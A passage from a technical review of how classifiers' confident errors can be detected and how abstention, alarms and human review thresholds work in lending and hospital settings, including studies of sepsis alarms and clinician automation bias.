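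Overfitting on this scale is easy with so many features. The average squared distance of cases from their own centre equals the number of features, so the first half's average distance of 30.8 implies at least 949 features. A covariance matrix for that many features has over 450,000 separate entries, and the researchers estimated it from fewer than 2,704 coughs. A hospital can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on cases it did not use to fit the reference. It would still need its own evidence that distance works, because this study used public audio and no hospital records.

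### Distance that adds to confidence

Distance can also rank predictions worse than chance. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 19 existing warning scores on photographs that were corrupted, stylised or unusually difficult. Confidence ranked correct predictions above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.85 for two networks, where 0.5 is chance. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.42 for one of these networks and 0.81 for the other.

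Shin and Kim argue that distance mostly measures how clearly an image belongs to a class, which confidence already reflects. Their detector, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the network's internal features vary most among correctly classified training images. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from a new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified images of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the confidence score into percentiles and combines their logarithms, giving confidence 70% to 95% of the weight, depending on the network.

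CANARY's gains were mostly small. On three networks, the average gap to a perfect ranking fell from 5.82 to 5.78 percentage points, from 6.14 to 5.69 and from 8.75 to 7.80. Networks with less useful confidence scores gained more. The better argument for CANARY is that it rarely does worse than confidence. Across five networks and 77 types of altered or difficult images, it matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 combinations, and the losses in the other three were negligible.

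All of this evidence comes from photographs. A logistic regression with a dozen fields has no comparable internal features, so a lender using one could not apply the method directly. Shin and Kim also point out that CANARY cannot detect an error if the input looks typical of the wrong class.

### A model that predicts errors

If a hospital has kept a record of its classifier's past errors, it can train a second model to predict new ones. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues did this for ensembles of three or five networks on twelve sets of medical images. They report that selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 68.2% lower than with a standard ensemble.

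Their second model has only two inputs, the ensemble's average confidence and a figure they call disagreement. This figure is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so it would be the same for applicants A and B. With two classes, it contains the same information as confidence. The second model could therefore improve the ranking only by learning that predictions in some high-confidence range are wrong more often than those in a lower range.

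A large improvement in average risk can also make little difference at the threshold a hospital uses. On one set of head scans, average risk with five networks fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. The published rates correspond to 30 test images. The standard ensemble withheld predictions on five of them and the new system on two, and each issued two wrong predictions. With the new system, the hospital would have made three fewer referrals and received the same number of wrong predictions.

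A second model that uses the whole record could catch more of these errors. If the 300 overconfident cases were applicants whose employer had just closed, and their files recorded it, the model could learn to flag them for review. But it would need enough examples, and a test set of 200 cases would contain only about six such applicants.

### Predictions that depend on one piece of evidence

Another test is to remove part of the evidence and check whether the prediction changes. Suppose a logistic regression gives two applicants z = −3, a 4.7% probability of default. One applicant's bureau score contributes −3.4 to z. If the lender replaces that score with a neutral value, z rises to 0.4 and the probability to 60%, so the label changes. The other applicant has six fields that contribute −0.5 each, and replacing any one of them raises the probability only to 7.6%.

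Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, turn this into a score. They replace one field at a time with a neutral value from the training data and rank the fields by how much the margin between the top two classes falls. They then remove the fields cumulatively in that order. The score combines how few removals change the label, how quickly the margin shrinks, and how little degradation of a field, such as noise or delay, changes the label.

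The test covered seven tabular datasets, three of them about credit. A prediction counted as brittle if its confidence was at least 0.90 and a separate set of random disturbances either changed its label or cut its margin by half. The table gives the AUC for ranking brittle predictions above stable ones.

| Credit dataset | AUC with confidence | AUC with the fragility score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-G | 0.369 | 0.868 |
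| Default | 0.321 | 0.962 |
| HELOC | 0.391 | 0.831 |

Across all seven datasets, the fragility score averaged 0.915, compared with 0.510 for the best of the ordinary confidence-based scores. Reviewing the 20% of predictions with the highest fragility scores would catch 88.9% of the brittle ones. In a more realistic test based on fields that were actually missing or unknown, the fragility score's AUC was 0.812, compared with 0.682 for the best existing method, which ranks fields by their influence on the prediction.

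Cenacchi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on loan data for these signals, but they test whether the signals predict brittleness, and a brittle prediction can be right. For example, three recent defaults may be enough to make an applicant a bad risk, even if the prediction changes when that field is removed. A wrong prediction can also stay the same after every removal if many fields support it. The comparison favours the fragility score, because the score and the definition of brittleness both come from disturbing the same fields. A lender could use the score to find applications that need a second look when a data feed fails, but the lender has no evidence yet that it catches wrong predictions when the data are complete.

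### Errors that leave no trace

Models trained on the same flawed labels can make the same mistake. If discharge summaries often omit sepsis in a certain kind of patient, five models trained on labels from those summaries will all learn to give such patients a low risk, and comparing the models will not reveal the error. Measuring how far these patients are from the training data will not reveal it either, because similar patients are common in that data. A second model trained to predict errors will not help, because it learns from the same labels. Correcting the labels would take a chart review.

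A missing variable is even harder to catch. The high-risk and low-risk patients in the earlier example all had an estimated risk of 2%. If their records are identical, every score computed from those records is the same for both groups. The hospital would need new data, such as the result of another laboratory test, to tell them apart.

Signals based on unfamiliarity can flag many correct predictions, because models often predict unusual cases correctly. Suppose a lender flags the most unusual 500 of 10,000 applications and the model is right on 90% of them. Underwriters then review 450 correct predictions to find 50 errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs of a review and an error, which also determine the cut-off for the signal.

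### Searching for confident errors

People can also look for confident errors directly. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier would mislabel, and paid more if the classifier was wrong with high confidence. The classifiers were meant to detect material such as hate speech. A worker who suspected that a classifier relied on certain slurs could look for hateful pages without those slurs. A random sample might never include such pages.

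In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) searched a fixed collection of cases for confident errors, which they called "unknown unknowns". They grouped confident predictions with similar features, asked a person for the true labels of a few cases, and concentrated on the groups where errors turned up. In one test, the classifier had learned from pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats, so dogs of other colours were a likely source of confident errors.

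Later researchers made such searches part of building datasets. On Dynabench, a platform launched in 2020, people write examples meant to fool a language model, others check the answers, and the confirmed errors become test or training data. Other researchers have automated the grouping with "slice discovery" methods, which look for clusters of similar cases on which a model does badly.

A lender cannot observe whether a made-up applicant would repay, so its staff would have to search past files with known outcomes. Hospital staff could start from a suspected problem, such as a faulty analyser, and check the charts of patients whose samples went through it. Such a search can reveal a group of cases on which the classifier is overconfident, but estimating how common confident errors are requires a random audit, because in a targeted search staff choose where to look.

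## How clinicians respond, and what hospital alarms have shown

Estimates of the benefit of abstention usually assume that clinicians judge the cases a model abstains on as well as they would have without the model. Estimates for alarms usually assume that someone acts on them. Experiments with clinicians and volunteers have tested the first assumption, and the record of sepsis alarms in US hospitals shows why the second is hard to meet.

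### A survey of 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

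The 45 written cases came from real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to settle the diagnoses. A model scored from 0 to 100 how likely each patient was to have each condition. Of the 135 predictions, the researchers picked out 28 on which the model's average accuracy was 10%, compared with 91% on the other 107.

Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. The researchers then introduced the model and randomly split the clinicians into two groups. In the remaining six cases, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28 bad ones. Half of these cases contained at least one bad prediction. Before continuing, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

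The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions that the model predicted badly.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(An earlier analysis of the same survey put diagnostic accuracy at 66%, 56% and 64%.)

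Showing clinicians the bad predictions lowered their share of correct treatment decisions by 12 percentage points. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. They missed more needed treatments and gave more unnecessary ones, and all three changes were statistically significant.

Withholding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about their original rate. But missed treatments remained about as common as when the bad predictions were shown, and significantly more common than without AI. Treatment accuracy recovered only partly, to 55%, although the remaining gap from the original 62% was not statistically significant.

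Missed diagnoses followed the same pattern, but neither increase was significant. Before collecting data, the researchers chose diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome, but the paper's main text reports treatments. The finding about missed treatments is therefore less secure than its significance test suggests. It also rests on 28 predictions and has wide confidence intervals, from 22% to 42% for missed treatments without AI and from 31% to 53% with the bad predictions withheld.

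Another weakness is that every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or the survey itself could have affected the later answers. Comparing the two groups that used the model would avoid this problem because clinicians were split between them at random, but Jabbour and colleagues compared each group's answers with those from the earlier cases, not with the other group's.

They suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, despite the check. Another possible cause is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, pneumonia may seem the better explanation. Forgetfulness is less likely, because clinicians had to rate all three conditions for every patient in the survey. Forgetting could matter more on a busy ward,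 where clinicians have no such form to fill in.

Experience with decision-support tools may change how clinicians respond to withheld predictions. When the model withheld its bad predictions, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. This is weak evidence that practice with these tools would solve the problem, because the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

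### The harm from an error that passes

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which no working system could do. With a confidence threshold, clinicians would still have seen any bad prediction that had an extreme score. The survey therefore measures how clinicians respond to abstention, not how well a model can pick out its own errors. Its other group is more informative about confident errors, because those clinicians saw the wrong predictions, as they would if the errors had passed a threshold.

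If a threshold caught 40 of every 100 bad predictions, clinicians would make the right treatment decision for about 52 of the 100 conditions at the survey's rates, compared with 50 if the system never abstained and 62 without AI. Even catching all 100 would raise the figure only to 55.

The same model helped on the other 107 predictions, which were good. Treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those in the abstention group. Weighting good and bad predictions by their shares in the 45 cases gives an overall treatment accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. Showing every prediction would no longer help overall if bad predictions rose from 21% of the total to about 29%, which could happen when a hospital starts using a model on unfamiliar patients.

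A real threshold might also lead clinicians to trust the remaining predictions more, because they would assume the system had already removed the doubtful ones. The survey could not test this properly because most of the predictions still shown were correct.

### Telling people that the model abstained

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment, found that a message about abstention helped. The researchers asked 198 online volunteers whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had abstained on all 80 photographs because its scores fell in an uncertain middle range. The researchers chose the photographs so that its predictions were right on exactly half.

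Each volunteer saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with its prediction and some with both. Volunteers were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note. The researchers believe the note made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not measure effort.

Predictions lowered accuracy overall. When the model was wrong and volunteers saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing and 8.7 points lower than with no message. A correct prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. The same photographs tended to be difficult for both people and the model, so volunteers were often already unsure when they saw a wrong prediction. Unsure volunteers were more likely to follow it.

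These results support hiding a doubtful prediction, at least when the question is a single yes or no. The clinicians had a harder task, with up to three conditions and some of the model's predictions still visible. That may explain why they missed more treatments after a deferral while the volunteers became more accurate. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data or for experts. They tried the survey on two specialists, and the note helped both, but two people are too few to show whether it helps experts in general.

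Evidence on whether people spot a model's mistakes is also mixed. Bondi and colleagues cite two studies. Green and Chen (2019) found that people making lending and pretrial decisions did not properly account for how well a risk model performed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff screening calls about child maltreatment recognised many of their model's mistakes.

The wildlife system had a larger problem, because most of its errors never reached a person. It referred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs to people. Its accuracy was 57.7% on those and 97.8% on the rest, so people received about 550 of its errors and roughly 3,300 went unreviewed. Referral did not guarantee a correction, either. On a set of photographs where the model was right 57.7% of the time, the volunteers would have been right about 60% of the time.

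### Adding doctors' errors to the model's

As in the endoscopy example, a hospital can add doctors' errors on referred patients to the model's errors on the rest. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (2024), did this for ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours. Their formula is:

joint risk at coverage τ = R_m(τ) + R_h(τ)

Here R_m is the number of model errors and R_h the number of doctor errors, each divided by the total number of patients. The data covered 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the scans, with about 14 assessments for each. Laboratory examination of tissue had established the true diagnosis.

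The model and doctors together did better than either alone, but only up to a certain number of referrals. Referring more patients than that made the results worse. An invented example shows why. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of its 200 least certain patients, and doctors are wrong on 20% of them. On the other 800 patients, the model is wrong on 8% and doctors on 12%. The model alone makes 124 errors and the doctors alone make 136. Referring only the 200 uncertain patients results in 104 errors, 40 by doctors and 64 by the model.

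Konuk and colleagues used existing assessments, so none of the doctors knew that a model had referred the patient. If knowing about the referral raised doctors' error rate on those 200 patients from 20% to 27%, total errors would rise to 118, and most of the advantage over the model alone would disappear. This seven-point increase matches the drop in treatment accuracy that Jabbour and colleagues saw when the model abstained. That drop was not statistically significant and came from a different task, but the example shows how much the usual calculation depends on doctors behaving as they do without AI.

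The size of the benefit is also uncertain because Konuk and colleagues used the test results to choose the best uncertainty measure for each model and the best coverage. On scans from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combined system improved F1, a score that balances missed cancers against false alarms, by about 4% and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. A hospital that had to fix its threshold in advance might do less well. The best coverage also changed with the setting, and patients from unfamiliar hospitals or machines generally needed more referrals.

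They also tried a second arrangement, in which a less experienced doctor and the model both assess every patient, and an expert decides whenever they disagree or the model abstains. Results depended less on the choice of model and threshold. This arrangement is better at catching confident errors, because the expert sees every case in which the doctor disagrees with the model, however confident the model is. It takes more of the doctors' time, and it fails when the doctor and the model make the same mistake.

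### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospital event alarms show how clinicians respond to predictions when other things also demand their attention. Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression that triggered an alarm when a patient's score was high.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random scores and well below what Epic had reported. At the usual alarm threshold, the model identified 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alarms were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer,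 Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

These rates imply that, in 10,000 hospital stays, about 700 patients would have sepsis. The model would identify about 230 of them and miss the other 470, or two-thirds. It would raise alarms in about 1,900 stays, nearly one in five, and staff would have to check those patients even though about 1,700 of the alarms would be false.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise, though he said the analysis was not wrong. The recorded time of onset matters because an alarm counts as a prediction only if it comes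 before then, so a later onset gives the model more time to raise one.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the alarm then alerts her to a condition she already suspects. Such an alarm can look accurate in the records without helping doctors on the ward.

### A better score, and still mostly false alarms

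Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. According to the company, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alarm threshold in each system so that the model would identify 60% of patients with sepsis before onset.

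| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

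The second version did better than the first in every system. With the threshold set the same way, the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value) was 7% to 14% for the first version and 13% to 26% for the second. Even with the second version, at least 74% of alarms were false in every system.

A high AUC does not prevent this when a condition is rare. The positive predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

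PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

MetroHealth had the best AUC and a specificity of 96%, compared with 88% in Oregon. But sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so a smaller share of its alarms were correct. The thresholds do not transfer either, since a score of 20 would set off an alarm in Michigan but in none of the other three systems.

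The last row of the table makes the 60% sensitivity look better than it is. In a simple form of abstention, Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because these scores are unreliable. The researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour and had no blood count. Counting these patients as missed lowers the share of sepsis patients identified to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory.

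The 60% threshold missed about 2,960 of the 7,401 sepsis patients who remained in the analysis. Someone who looks only at patients without an alarm could easily overlook these misses, since 97% to 99% of those patients did not have sepsis. As with the GiveMe loans, that percentage is high mostly because the event is rare.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that follows when staff receive many false alarms. The workload can be heavy even with the improved model. The Michigan figures imply about 50 flagged patients a day, about 7 of whom later developed sepsis.

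The Epic model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can trigger repeated alerts, and counting each flagged patient once understates how many alerts staff see. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated the model's second version by hospital stay and by individual prediction. The AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alarms were correct when counted by stay. When counted by prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and about 4% of alarms were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The paper warns that staff probably could not keep up with this many alerts in routine care and might stop engaging with them.

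The four-system study found a similar contrast. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one who would develop it at any later point in the stay. The same score may therefore be reliable enough for putting a patient on a watch list but not for calling a nurse to the bedside at once.

Hospitals can silence repeat alerts. A patient whose score stays high for 24 hours produces 96 scores above the threshold, but a rule that silences alerts for 8 hours after each one leaves only three alerts. This makes the alarm less annoying but no more accurate, since the same patients set it off. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest having a bedside nurse or a short team meeting separate the true alarms from the false ones, which moves the work of checking alarms to other people.

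Their study did not measure how often staff responded to alarms, which a hospital must know to judge what an alarm achieves. Suppose an alarm identifies 60% of sepsis patients and staff act on half of all alarms, true and false alike. The alarm then leads to action for 30% of sepsis patients. If the hospital lowers the threshold to identify 80%, but the extra false alarms reduce the response rate to 35%, the figure drops to 28%, so the more sensitive alarm would help fewer patients. The effect of lowering the threshold depends on how quickly attention declines, so the hospital should record responses before and after changing it. Fatigue also affects how high the positive predictive value must be for an alarm to be worth having.

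Uncertainty alerts would add to the same workload. A nurse who already gets 24 false alerts for every true one has little reason to welcome them. In the survey of clinicians, withholding predictions also made cases seem slightly harder, raising the average difficulty rating from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale.

### When treatment changes the outcome data

An alarm can change the records that a hospital later uses to evaluate the alarm. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture from blood or another body fluid, given at least two doses of antibiotics and recorded new organ dysfunction. An alarm can prompt staff to take the culture and give the antibiotics.

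Suppose 100 patients trigger alarms and 15 of them have sepsis. Ten others have organ failure from another cause, and the alarms lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for them. All ten now meet the definition of sepsis, so 25 of the alarms count as correct and the measured positive predictive value is 25% instead of 15%.

Successful treatment causes the opposite error. If five of the 15 sepsis patients get antibiotics early enough to prevent organ failure, they no longer meet the definition of sepsis. Their alarms then count as false, even though they were the most useful ones.

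Confident misses can disappear from the data. Suppose the model gives low scores to another 10 patients with sepsis, and staff never suspect an infection in four of them. Because those four get no cultures or antibiotics, the hospital records them as patients without sepsis and counts their low scores as correct predictions. It therefore counts 15 patients identified and 6 missed, a sensitivity of 71%, when the true figure is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The lender in the earlier example had the same problem with good applicants it refused, but a hospital can still look for its missing cases by reviewing charts.

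Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alarms may have influenced doctors' orders and made the model look more accurate. They argue that the effect was probably limited because the rate of sepsis did not change after the second version went live. All four systems had also been using alarms from the first version, so the routine stayed the same.

The unchanged rate of recorded sepsis is only moderately reassuring, because both periods had alarms. If the old and new versions prompted similar numbers of extra cultures and prescriptions, the rate would stay the same however many there were. The comparison may also favour the new version, because the old one ran silently while the new one's alarms reached staff, and any orders those alarms prompted would count in its favour. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alarms for patient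 care.

Ostermayer and colleagues describe a related loop in two county emergency departments in Houston. The first version's alarms may have prompted the antibiotics and cultures that then fed into its score. A patient's score could therefore rise because of the alarm, even if the patient's condition had not changed.

### Marking patients as indeterminate

COMPOSER, another sepsis model, combines an event alarm with abstention. It labels a patient indeterminate, instead of giving a risk, when the patient's record differs too much from the cases used to develop the model. It sets that threshold with a conformal method, which compares new records with past ones. In the earlier example, an unusual value pushed a logistic regression's predicted risk down to 0.03%. A rule like COMPOSER's could replace that falsely reassuring number with a warning that the model cannot give a reliable risk for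 this patient. The rule would not help with a sepsis patient whose record looks ordinary.

Wong, Currey and colleagues write that the second Epic model's AUC is generally lower than those reported for COMPOSER and two other leading models. This is weak evidence that COMPOSER is better, because the studies used different patients and the Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. Abstention also complicates the comparison, because leaving out indeterminate patients can raise a model's measured accuracy, as leaving out patients without a blood count did for Epic. To judge a model that abstains, a hospital needs to know how many patients it marks as indeterminate and how many of them turn out to have sepsis.

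*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of COMPOSER on patients by comparing care before and after a hospital began using it. This comparison includes how staff responded, which tests on stored data leave out. But it cannot by itself separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period, such as new staff, extra training or a different mix of infections.

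An alarm can also appear to save lives by changing who counts as a sepsis patient. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients in the year before it introduces an alarm, and 100 of them die. The next year it has 1,000 similar patients and 100 die again, but the alarm leads doctors to test and treat another 200 people with milder illness, four of whom die. If all 200 now meet the definition of sepsis, mortality falls from 10% to 8.7% without the alarm having saved anyone. The hospital could detect this by also tracking deaths among everyone admitted with a suspected infection or failing organs, whether or not they were later recorded as having sepsis. A stronger design would introduce the alarm in different wards at different times, in random order, so that the hospital could compare wards with and without it over the same period.

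## Setting thresholds from costs and review capacity

Referring more cases for human review can reduce a lender's or hospital's errors, but it also increases spending on reviews. The best threshold for referral depends on the losses or harm that errors cause, the cost of reviews, how often the classifier and the reviewers are wrong, and how many cases staff can review.

### Chow's rule

Suppose every automatic error costs L, every referral costs R, and reviewers are always right. If a label has a probability q of being wrong, issuing it costs qL on average, while a referral costs R. The system should therefore refer the case when:

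q > R / L

This is Chow's rule, published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, so the system refers every case with p between 20% and 80%. The rule depends only on which side of a limit p falls, so cases with p = 88% and p = 96% get the same treatment. A mistake in p therefore does no harm unless it moves the case across a limit, which overconfidence can do. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

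Costs can also differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each case has its own referral cost, measured against the cost of an error. For a lender, the size of the loan matters most. If a review costs $50 and a default loses 40% of the loan, a $5,000 application is worth reviewing before approval when the risk of default is above 2.5%. For a $50,000 application, the threshold is 0.25%.

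### When a miss costs more than a false positive

Let M be the cost of missing a sick patient, F the cost of treating a healthy one, and R the cost of a referral. For a patient with risk p, the label "healthy" costs pM on average and the label "sick" costs (1 − p)F. Referral is the cheapest choice when R is below both, which gives a range:

R/M < p < 1 − R/F

With M = 100, F = 10 and R = 2, the hospital should refer patients with risks between 2% and 80%. The table shows the average cost of each choice, with the lowest-cost choice last.

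| Risk p | Label "healthy" | Label "sick" | Refer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | label "healthy" |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | refer |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 2 | refer |
| 90% | 90 | 1 | 2 | label "sick" |

No single threshold on max(p, 1 − p) produces this range. A threshold of 0.98 would also refer patients with risks between 80% and 98%, and a threshold of 0.8 would automatically label patients with risks between 2% and 20%. If a referral cost more than about 9, the range would disappear, and the hospital should label every patient automatically, using a cut-off of F/(M + F), or 9.1%.

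Reviewers also make mistakes, which can narrow the range considerably. Suppose they miss 10% of sick patients and wrongly treat 5% of healthy ones. Referring a patient then costs an average of 2 + 10 = 12 if the patient is sick and 2.5 if healthy. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulae for referral costs that differ between the two classes. With these numbers, the range shrinks to 2.8% to 38%. The upper limit falls so far because most patients near the top of the old range are sick, and a reviewer who misses one in ten of them does more harm than treating everyone.

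In the survey by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when the model withheld its bad predictions. If reviewers missed that many, referral would be the best choice only for patients whose predicted probability of needing treatment is between about 4% and 15%. The survey's cases were unusually hard, but a hospital that assumes perfect reviewers will refer some patients whom it should treat without review.

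When all errors cost the same, the correction is simpler. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) considers software that reads bank statements and invoices. Reviewing an output is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the reviewer's error rate, c the cost of a review and L the cost of an error. If r is 5% and c/L is 2%, outputs that are less than 93% likely to be right are worth reviewing.

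### Two thresholds and a review budget

An organisation can also fix the number of reviews, rather than assign a cost to each one, and look for the best pair of thresholds. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) label cases below a lower threshold negative and cases above an upper one positive, and send the rest to people. If the aim is to maximise accuracy, the value of reviewing a case with predicted probability p of being positive is min(p, 1 − p), the chance that the automatic label is wrong. The best policy is therefore to review the cases with p closest to 50%.

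They tried 900 pairs of thresholds on 10,000 simulated cases, with most scores near 0 or 1. When people reviewed 20% of cases, the best pair gave an F1 of about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. (The objective that they print counts only correctly labelled positives, so labelling every case positive would maximise it without any reviews. The F1 results do not have this problem.)

Muric and Minton also applied the method to their own software for matching records that describe the same thing. The estimated F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. But they had no true labels for these pairs, so they calculated F1 from the software's own scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. That calculation would not reveal a group of pairs with overconfident scores. They recommend checking calibration before choosing thresholds, but an overall check can also miss such a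 group.

### High-risk patients with low scores

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 0.5%. With the costs above, the hospital should accept the label "healthy" for all of them, since 0.5% is well below 2%. But now suppose that a share e of these patients has a true risk of 60%, and the rest have the stated 0.5%. The average risk in the band is:

0.005 × (1 − e) + 0.6 × e

This exceeds 2% once e passes 0.015/0.595, or about 2.5%. At that point, 25 hidden high-risk patients account for about 15 of the 20 cases in the band, and accepting the band costs as much as referring it. The table's last column shows the hospital's cost if it could refer only the hidden patients.

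| Hidden share e | Accept the band | Refer the band | Refer only the hidden patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,095 | 2,000 | 515 |
| 2.5% | 1,988 | 2,000 | 538 |
| 5% | 3,475 | 2,000 | 575 |

All 1,000 patients have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The hospital can refer all of them, review a random sample, or use a second signal to look for the hidden patients.

Referring every patient in the band for review is safest but often impossible, because most patients have low scores when a condition is rare. If 8,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are in the band, staff would have to review all 8,000.

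Reviewing a random sample does little good directly. Reviewing a fifth of the band finds a fifth of the cases, and the total cost always falls between the cost of accepting the whole band and the cost of referring it. The hospital benefits by learning about e. In a sample of 200 patients, it should find about one case if the scores are right and about seven if e is 5%. It would find four or more cases about 2% of the time if the scores are right and 92% of the time if e is 5%, so even a sample this small can show that the band is unsafe.

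A perfect second signal would save 580 when e is 1% and 1,425 when e is 5%, compared with the lower of the other two columns. Real signals, such as disagreement among models or distance from familiar cases, miss some of the hidden patients and raise false alarms.

### When a second signal should raise an alarm

For a case that the classifier would otherwise label automatically, let q be the probability of an error given the second signal's value. Let A be the loss that a review averts when the label is wrong. If an error costs 100 and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, A is 80. Reviewing the case averts qA on average and costs R, so the system should raise an alarm when:

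q > R / A

If reviewers correct every error, the cut-off for missed cases is 2/100, or 2%. At an 80% correction rate, it is 2.5%. (If reviewers sometimes spoil correct labels, the expected cost of that belongs in R.)

Suppose 10,000 confident cases contain 100 errors, and the signal raises an alarm for 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct labels. That produces 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 14% of the 575 alarms are right. Reviewing them all costs 1,150, at 2 per review. If all the errors are missed cases that cost 100 each, and reviewers correct every error they see, the reviews avert a loss of 8,000. If the errors are false positives that cost 10 each, the reviews avert only 800, less than their cost, and the hospital would do better without the alarm.

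The next table keeps the same signal and changes the error rate among the 10,000 cases. The fifth column assumes that each error costs 100.

| Error rate | Correct alarms | All alarms | Positive predictive value | Loss averted minus review cost | Likelihood ratio needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 508 | 1.6% | −215 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 538 | 7.4% | 2,925 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 80 | 575 | 13.9% | 6,850 | 2.0 |
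| 5% | 400 | 875 | 45.7% | 38,250 | 0.4 |

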